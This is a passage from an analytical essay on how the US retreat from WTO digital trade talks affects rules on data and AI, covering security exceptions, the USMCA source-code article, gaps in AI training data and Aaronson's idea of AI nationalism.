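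WTO panels have rejected that view. In December 2022 they ruled against the United States over its tariffs on steel and aluminum and its labeling of goods from Hong Kong. Rangel and colleagues go too far in concluding that a country must be at war or close to it to use the exception, and that the exception is "completely ineffective". Russia successfully invoked it against Ukraine in 2019, and in 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break in relations with Qatar was an emergency, although the two countries were not fighting. The United States also appealed both defeats to an Appellate Body that had lacked the members to hear cases since 2019, which left the rulings without effect.

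Still, the bulk data rule would be vulnerable under this text because the rule has no end date and a panel might not regard long-term rivalry with China as an emergency. Since its 2003 agreement with Singapore, the United States has used a better clause in its trade agreements, which has no list of categories and lets each country decide what its security requires. Under the agreements with Peru and South Korea, a panel must even accept the defense once a government invokes it.

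On security, Aaronson is right if the WTO agreement would have used the American clause, but probably wrong if it would have copied the WTO's own, as the Agreement on Electronic Commerce does. Rangel and colleagues accept that an American-style clause would protect security laws, but they question whether it is wise to promise free data flows to geopolitical rivals if the promise needs such a large exception.

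### An example: source code for a bias audit

Suppose the United States passes a law requiring developers of AI hiring software to give a regulator their source code so the regulator can check for discrimination. A Canadian developer objects, and Canada brings a case under the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement. Article 19.16 of the agreement bars a government from demanding the source code of software owned by a person of another party, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software.

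The article protects only foreign-owned software. The regulator could demand code from an American company without breaching the article, unless the company had moved ownership of the software to a Canadian or Mexican subsidiary. This supports Aaronson's argument, because the technology companies that Congress most wanted to regulate are American.

The article lets a regulator or court obtain the code of foreign software for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorized disclosure. If job applicants complain that the Canadian product rejects older people, the regulator can demand its code. The Internet Association, an industry group that supported the agreement, also accepts in its summary, *USMCA Supercharging Digital Trade for American Businesses and Workers*, that the article does not block specific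 regulatory proceedings.

It is less clear whether the article allows a routine audit of every product before it goes on sale, because the wording supports either reading. The United States would argue that each audit is a specific examination. Canada would reply that an audit required for every product is not specific, and is a condition of sale, which the article forbids.

If Canada won that argument, the United States would need another defense. Barfield, who opposed the withdrawal, has cited the agreement's public policy exception as leaving room for AI regulation, but that exception covers only data flows. The United States would have to use the agreement's general exceptions, which come from GATS, and argue that the audit is necessary to enforce its laws against discrimination. Canada would suggest a milder alternative, such as testing the software's decisions without seeing the code.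 CEPR reports that experts consider tests with access to the code much better, and such evidence would give the United States a reasonable chance. The United States would also need to make the same demand of American developers.

Giving the code to journalists, academics or trade unions would probably break the rule, because the article mentions only regulators and courts. CEPR thinks proper public oversight needs these outsiders. It's less clear whether the rule would bar giving the code to an independent auditor working for the regulator, which might be acceptable if the auditor kept it secret.

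Source code may also reveal little about bias in a modern AI model, because the model's behavior depends heavily on its weights, the numbers it learns during training. The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. Weights do not fit that definition well, so a regulator might be free to demand them. ICPA lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible results of the current review of the agreement.

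The example supports Aaronson on investigations of particular products and on American regulation of American companies, but it supports Wallach and Rangel on routine audits, where a regulator could not be sure of its legal position until a panel had ruled. Negotiators could have removed most of that doubt by adding routine audits to the list of permitted purposes.

The rule would restrict foreign regulators more than American ones, because American companies own so much of the world's software. Tai considered this a reason for restraint, and said in February 2024 that the United States should leave other countries room to regulate "legitimately in the public interest", even when the companies were American. Project DISCO's *Friendly Fire*, an industry reply, objected that many governments use the public interest as a cover for protecting local firms. Governments do both, and a demand for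 source code can serve either purpose.

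## What does Aaronson think the retreat means for rules on data and AI?

Aaronson thinks the US retreat makes common rules for data less likely, and that without them AI developers will struggle to build accurate and representative datasets. She has been right to expect fragmented rules. Her argument about datasets is weaker, because a rule on free data flows would remove only one of several obstacles to better data. She has also doubted for years that trade agreements are a good way to govern data, although her articles on the withdrawal barely mention this.

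### Her argument about training data

In Fortune in December 2023, Aaronson wrote that chatbots learn mainly from proprietary data, which developers collect, create or buy, and from data scraped from the web, which they copy in bulk. Scraped data has the same errors and gaps as the internet. She concluded that American firms needed more and better data to improve their models, and that this was "only possible if many nations agree" to rules on free data flows at the WTO.

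Aaronson explained the gaps two months later, in her reply to Wallach and Rangel. Most of the web is by and about people who are online. Between 80 and 90 percent of people use the internet in Europe, the Americas and a group of former Soviet states, but only 64 percent do in Asia-Pacific countries and 40 percent in Africa. She cited an estimate by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, that 34 percent of the world's population had never used the internet as of 2022, most of them in rural areas of developing countries. The gap has since narrowed, and the ITU estimated that 2.2 billion people, or about a quarter of the world, were offline in 2025.

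She also quoted a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that developers may choose datasets because they are easy to get rather than because they are suitable. Companies can fill some gaps with synthetic (computer-generated) data. But she thought broader datasets required access to more of the world's data, and that only a multilateral agreement with clear rules and exceptions could provide that access.

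### What a free-flow rule would change

Her description of the data is sound. If anything, the ITU figures understate the problem, because people who go online only to read or to send private messages leave little for developers to scrape.

Aaronson's claim that better data is "only possible" with WTO rules is questionable. Developers have greatly improved AI models since December 2023, even though the WTO still has no rule on free data flows. The models may still work worse for some people than for others.

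A company can also get the data it lacks through a contract, without a trade agreement. In *Data Is Different*, Aaronson (2018) described a deal between Zimbabwe and CloudWalk, a Chinese start-up whose facial recognition system had learned from Chinese faces. Zimbabwe would send CloudWalk a database of its citizens' faces, which the company could use to make the system more accurate for other people. Aaronson warned that Zimbabwe's government could use the system to watch its citizens more closely, so a more representative dataset is not always good for the people in it.

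A developer might want medical scans from rural Africa to train a diagnostic tool. If the local clinics have no scanners, a trade rule cannot create the scans. If a hospital has them, it may refuse to share them or ask too high a price, and privacy law may require the patients' consent. A free-flow rule helps only if the hospital is willing, the law allows the use and the government still blocks the transfer. Some governments do block transfers, so the rule would help in some cases. But governments could often invoke the exceptions for privacy and security to protect health and location records, which are among the data developers most want.

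The rule would do even less for scraped data, because a developer can usually copy a public website from abroad without asking any government. Website owners are a bigger obstacle. Between April 2023 and April 2024, they put AI-specific restrictions on five percent of the data in three widely used training datasets, according to BetaKit's *Academics, nonprofits caught in middle of data consent fight*. OECD (2026) describes many lawsuits over scraping and growing demand for specialized data from experts. A WTO rule on data flows would not require publishers to open their sites, nor would it settle whether scraping breaks copyright law.

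Two months before the withdrawal, Aaronson (2023) examined in *Data Dysphoria* how scraping affects copyright holders and people whom privacy laws are supposed to protect. In *Data Disquiet*, a March 2024 paper summarized by her Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, she recommended incentives for developers to be more open and accountable about how they build datasets. A government can offer those incentives without a trade agreement, and they would do more for accuracy than a free-flow rule.

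A free-flow rule might even hurt the countries whose people are missing from the data. In early 2018, Aaronson suggested in *Data Minefield?* that developing countries could make companies pay for their citizens' data, and that countries with large populations would have the most leverage. The broad American rule might have prevented this, because a charge on data leaving the country could count as a restriction. Rangel and colleagues argue the same about taxes on data sales.

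Katherine Tai was also worried about bias in AI, and Barfield quotes her warning that "algorithms can perpetuate human biases". She used this as a reason to hold back on digital trade rules, while Aaronson used it as a reason to agree on them. Better data can reduce some kinds of bias, but regulators still need the power to check whether it has done so.

By November 2024 she had softened her claim. Aaronson (2024), in *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI*, wrote that without shared rules it would be "harder" to create accurate, complete and representative datasets, a claim that is much easier to defend. Her warning that users might lose trust in flawed AI and turn to other ways of analyzing data is more speculative, because people often keep using technology they distrust. In a 2019 poll she cites elsewhere, 78 percent of 25,000 internet users were concerned about their privacy online but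 still used the internet.

### Her doubts about trade agreements

On 6 November 2023, two weeks after the withdrawal, the Financial Times' *Why AI and data might not belong in trade deals* (2023) reported that Aaronson considered the case for including data flows in trade agreements "strongly conflicted". The column links to her "latest paper", very probably *Building trust in digital trade will require a rethink of trade policy-making* (Aaronson, 2023), in which she calls herself "deeply ambivalent" about using trade agreements to govern data.

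Aaronson's main reason for using trade agreements is that, unlike OECD guidelines, they are binding and governments can usually bring disputes under them. Six of the seven agreements she compared had binding rules on data flows that a party could enforce through a dispute. The exception was the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific agreement that includes China, under which governments are supposed to settle such disagreements by consultation.

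Even binding rules may achieve little if governments do not enforce them. The Financial Times columnist, whose column TRAILS reposted in full, noted that India and Brazil had banned some apps and that no other government had managed to challenge such bans as an illegal restraint of trade.

Her doubts go back to *Data Is Different*, where Aaronson lists six ways in which data differs from other things that countries trade:

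- The supplier and the customer do not need to be in the same place.
- Data moves so often, and its location is so hard to determine, that officials struggle to say what is an import and whose law applies.
- Many kinds of data are public goods, so restricting them can reduce growth and innovation.
- Data travels over a shared internet, but companies, users and governments do not share responsibility for its stability equally.
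- Much of it is personal, and the people it describes do not control it.
- Much of it moves without a sale. The US Commerce Department divided cross-border data flows into four types, and only one involved a transaction at a market price. The others include government communications, files that a company sends between its own offices, and free email.

Some of these differences are less unusual than she suggests. A consultant can also advise a foreign client without meeting them, and trade rules have long covered such services. Her strongest point is about personal data. A company that exports steel normally owns it, but when a company exports customer records, the customers still have an interest in how those records are used and no part in the deal.

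She was also unhappy with how governments make trade agreements and what the agreements leave out. The talks are secret, which is a poor way to win the trust of people who already suspect large platforms of having too much influence. Four of the seven agreements mention trust, but none explains how to build it. None deals with internet shutdowns, disinformation or ransomware, although all three can disrupt trade and worry users. CITP, a British trade research center, also thinks trade policy is poorly suited to building trust in data flows.

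In *Data Is Different* Aaronson recommended that governments "first work at the national level" on a strategy for public and personal data, and then make their different systems compatible. She also wanted them to clarify the WTO's rules and exceptions, agree on which practices distort trade, and limit how countries may retaliate. Tai similarly wanted the United States to decide its own policy before accepting strict international rules. By 2024 Aaronson was arguing that a country could do both at once. The two positions are compatible, since a government can negotiate while it writes its laws, but her criticism of USTR would have been fairer if she had acknowledged how much they agreed.

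Aaronson has also become more confident about exceptions. In *Data Minefield?*, she wrote that policy makers needed "greater clarity" about when they could use exceptions to protect citizens from the misuse of algorithms. In her 2023 paper on trust, she worried that without clear guidance the exceptions could become the rule. A year later, she told Wallach and Rangel that the existing exceptions gave the United States the policy space it wanted, though she cited no new ruling that had made them clearer.

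Her best answer to all this, from February 2024, is that "whether we like it or not", the WTO was where some 90 governments were negotiating rules for data. People who think trade agreements are a poor tool can still want the United States to help write them.

The Financial Times columnist doubted that the US retreat gave up much. The columnist thought WTO members would never have agreed to strong, binding rules on free data flows, because the European Union had reservations and China wanted to keep its controls. If so, the likely alternative to the retreat was a weak rule, which might still have given Aaronson some of the clarity she had asked for in 2018 but would not have opened up the world's data to AI developers.

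### AI nationalism

Since 2024 Aaronson has described the US retreat as part of a wider competition among governments over AI. She uses the term "AI nationalism" for a country favoring its own AI development, often at other countries' expense. She published her first paper on the subject, *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects*, in September 2024 and developed it into a journal article, *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson 2025).

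The second half of that title comes from the economist Joan Robinson, who used it in the 1930s for policies that benefit one country at the expense of the rest. Aaronson applies it to the United States, which has restricted China's access to advanced chips, American investment and Americans' personal data. She could not think of another case in which one country had denied another so many of a product's components.

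Other governments favor their own developers in milder ways. Only European users can access the European Union's "AI factories", which provide supercomputers for training models. Japan, however, has deliberately opened its data-sharing projects to foreign companies. Privacy laws can distort trade too, even if that is not their purpose. By 2024, the European Union had recognized only 15 countries as protecting personal data well enough to receive it freely.

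She treats the WTO withdrawal as only a small part of this story. She thinks it ironic that the United States was rethinking its support for free data flows just as its AI companies needed a constant supply of new data. But the WTO proposals did not cover chips or investment, and the chip controls began in 2022, a year before the withdrawal. The United States could have kept supporting free data flows and still pursued most of the policies she criticizes.

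Aaronson also argues that the United States needs Chinese data for its AI to be "world class". This is a poor argument against the American restrictions on data, because they stop Americans' data from going to China, not Chinese data from leaving it. The main barrier to Chinese data leaving is China's own rules, which require security reviews for some transfers. Foreign companies have complained that they do not know what counts as "important data" under these rules. American restrictions might encourage China to tighten them, but her main example of Chinese retaliation is about software. In 2022 China ordered state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027.

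"Beggar-thy-neighbor" is also a debatable description of the chip controls. American officials say the controls are aimed at military uses, and Aaronson herself points out that export controls often hurt American firms that depend on Chinese customers. A policy that reduces sales for a country's own companies looks more like a security measure than an attempt to gain economically at China's expense. Her argument that the policy is inconsistent is stronger, because the United States has not denied the same things to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are also authoritarian.

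Aaronson says her cases are selective and that most countries have not adopted such policies. One World Bank study found that US export controls had reduced innovation in both countries, but she finds "no clear answer" in the wider research on competition and innovation.

Instead of restricting transfers, Aaronson proposes a rule called purpose limitation, which would bar a company from selling data for a purpose it did not state when it collected the data. This would protect Americans from domestic data brokers as well as foreign governments. Neither this rule nor limits on transfers would stop hackers.

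### Fragmented rules

In her November 2024 essay, Aaronson noted that the text of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce had no rule on free data flows and did not mention AI. She blamed this partly on the most powerful countries, saying that China, India and the United States all wanted freedom to set their own policies, and that many officials cared more about winning at AI than about the "tedious process" of agreeing on international rules.

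Trade deals since then support her expectation of fragmented rules. ITIF (2026) calls the Agreement on Electronic Commerce "much weaker" than the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement. Indonesia's July 2025 promise concerned personal data going to the United States, so it would not help a company send the same data to Japan. A company active in all these countries has to work out which promise, if any, covers each transfer.

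The rules were fragmented long before the US retreat. In *Data Is Different*, Aaronson cited a WTO staff study of 75 trade agreements with e-commerce provisions. The agreements differed in their aims and definitions, and the 44 that covered personal data imposed very different obligations. The United States, the European Union and China already had competing approaches, and countries that traded heavily with more than one of them faced higher costs. The US withdrawal made this patchwork harder to replace.

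The central message of the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* is that AI can spread the gains from trade widely, but only if governments adopt the right policies and cooperate to keep digital regulation from fragmenting. Aaronson has since assessed the WTO's findings on AI, probably those in this report. She also commented on an early draft of a WTO report on AI.

She recommends that the WTO work with civil society groups that understand competition policy and data governance, and do more research on global issues related to trade. She also wants it to use its trade policy reviews, in which members regularly examine each other's policies, to learn more about data markets. These proposals are more modest than the global rules she called for in 2023, but more realistic because members would not have to agree on a new treaty. A review cannot make a government allow a data transfer, but it could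 show which governments restrict data. It could also show who collects and buys data, which policy makers know little about.
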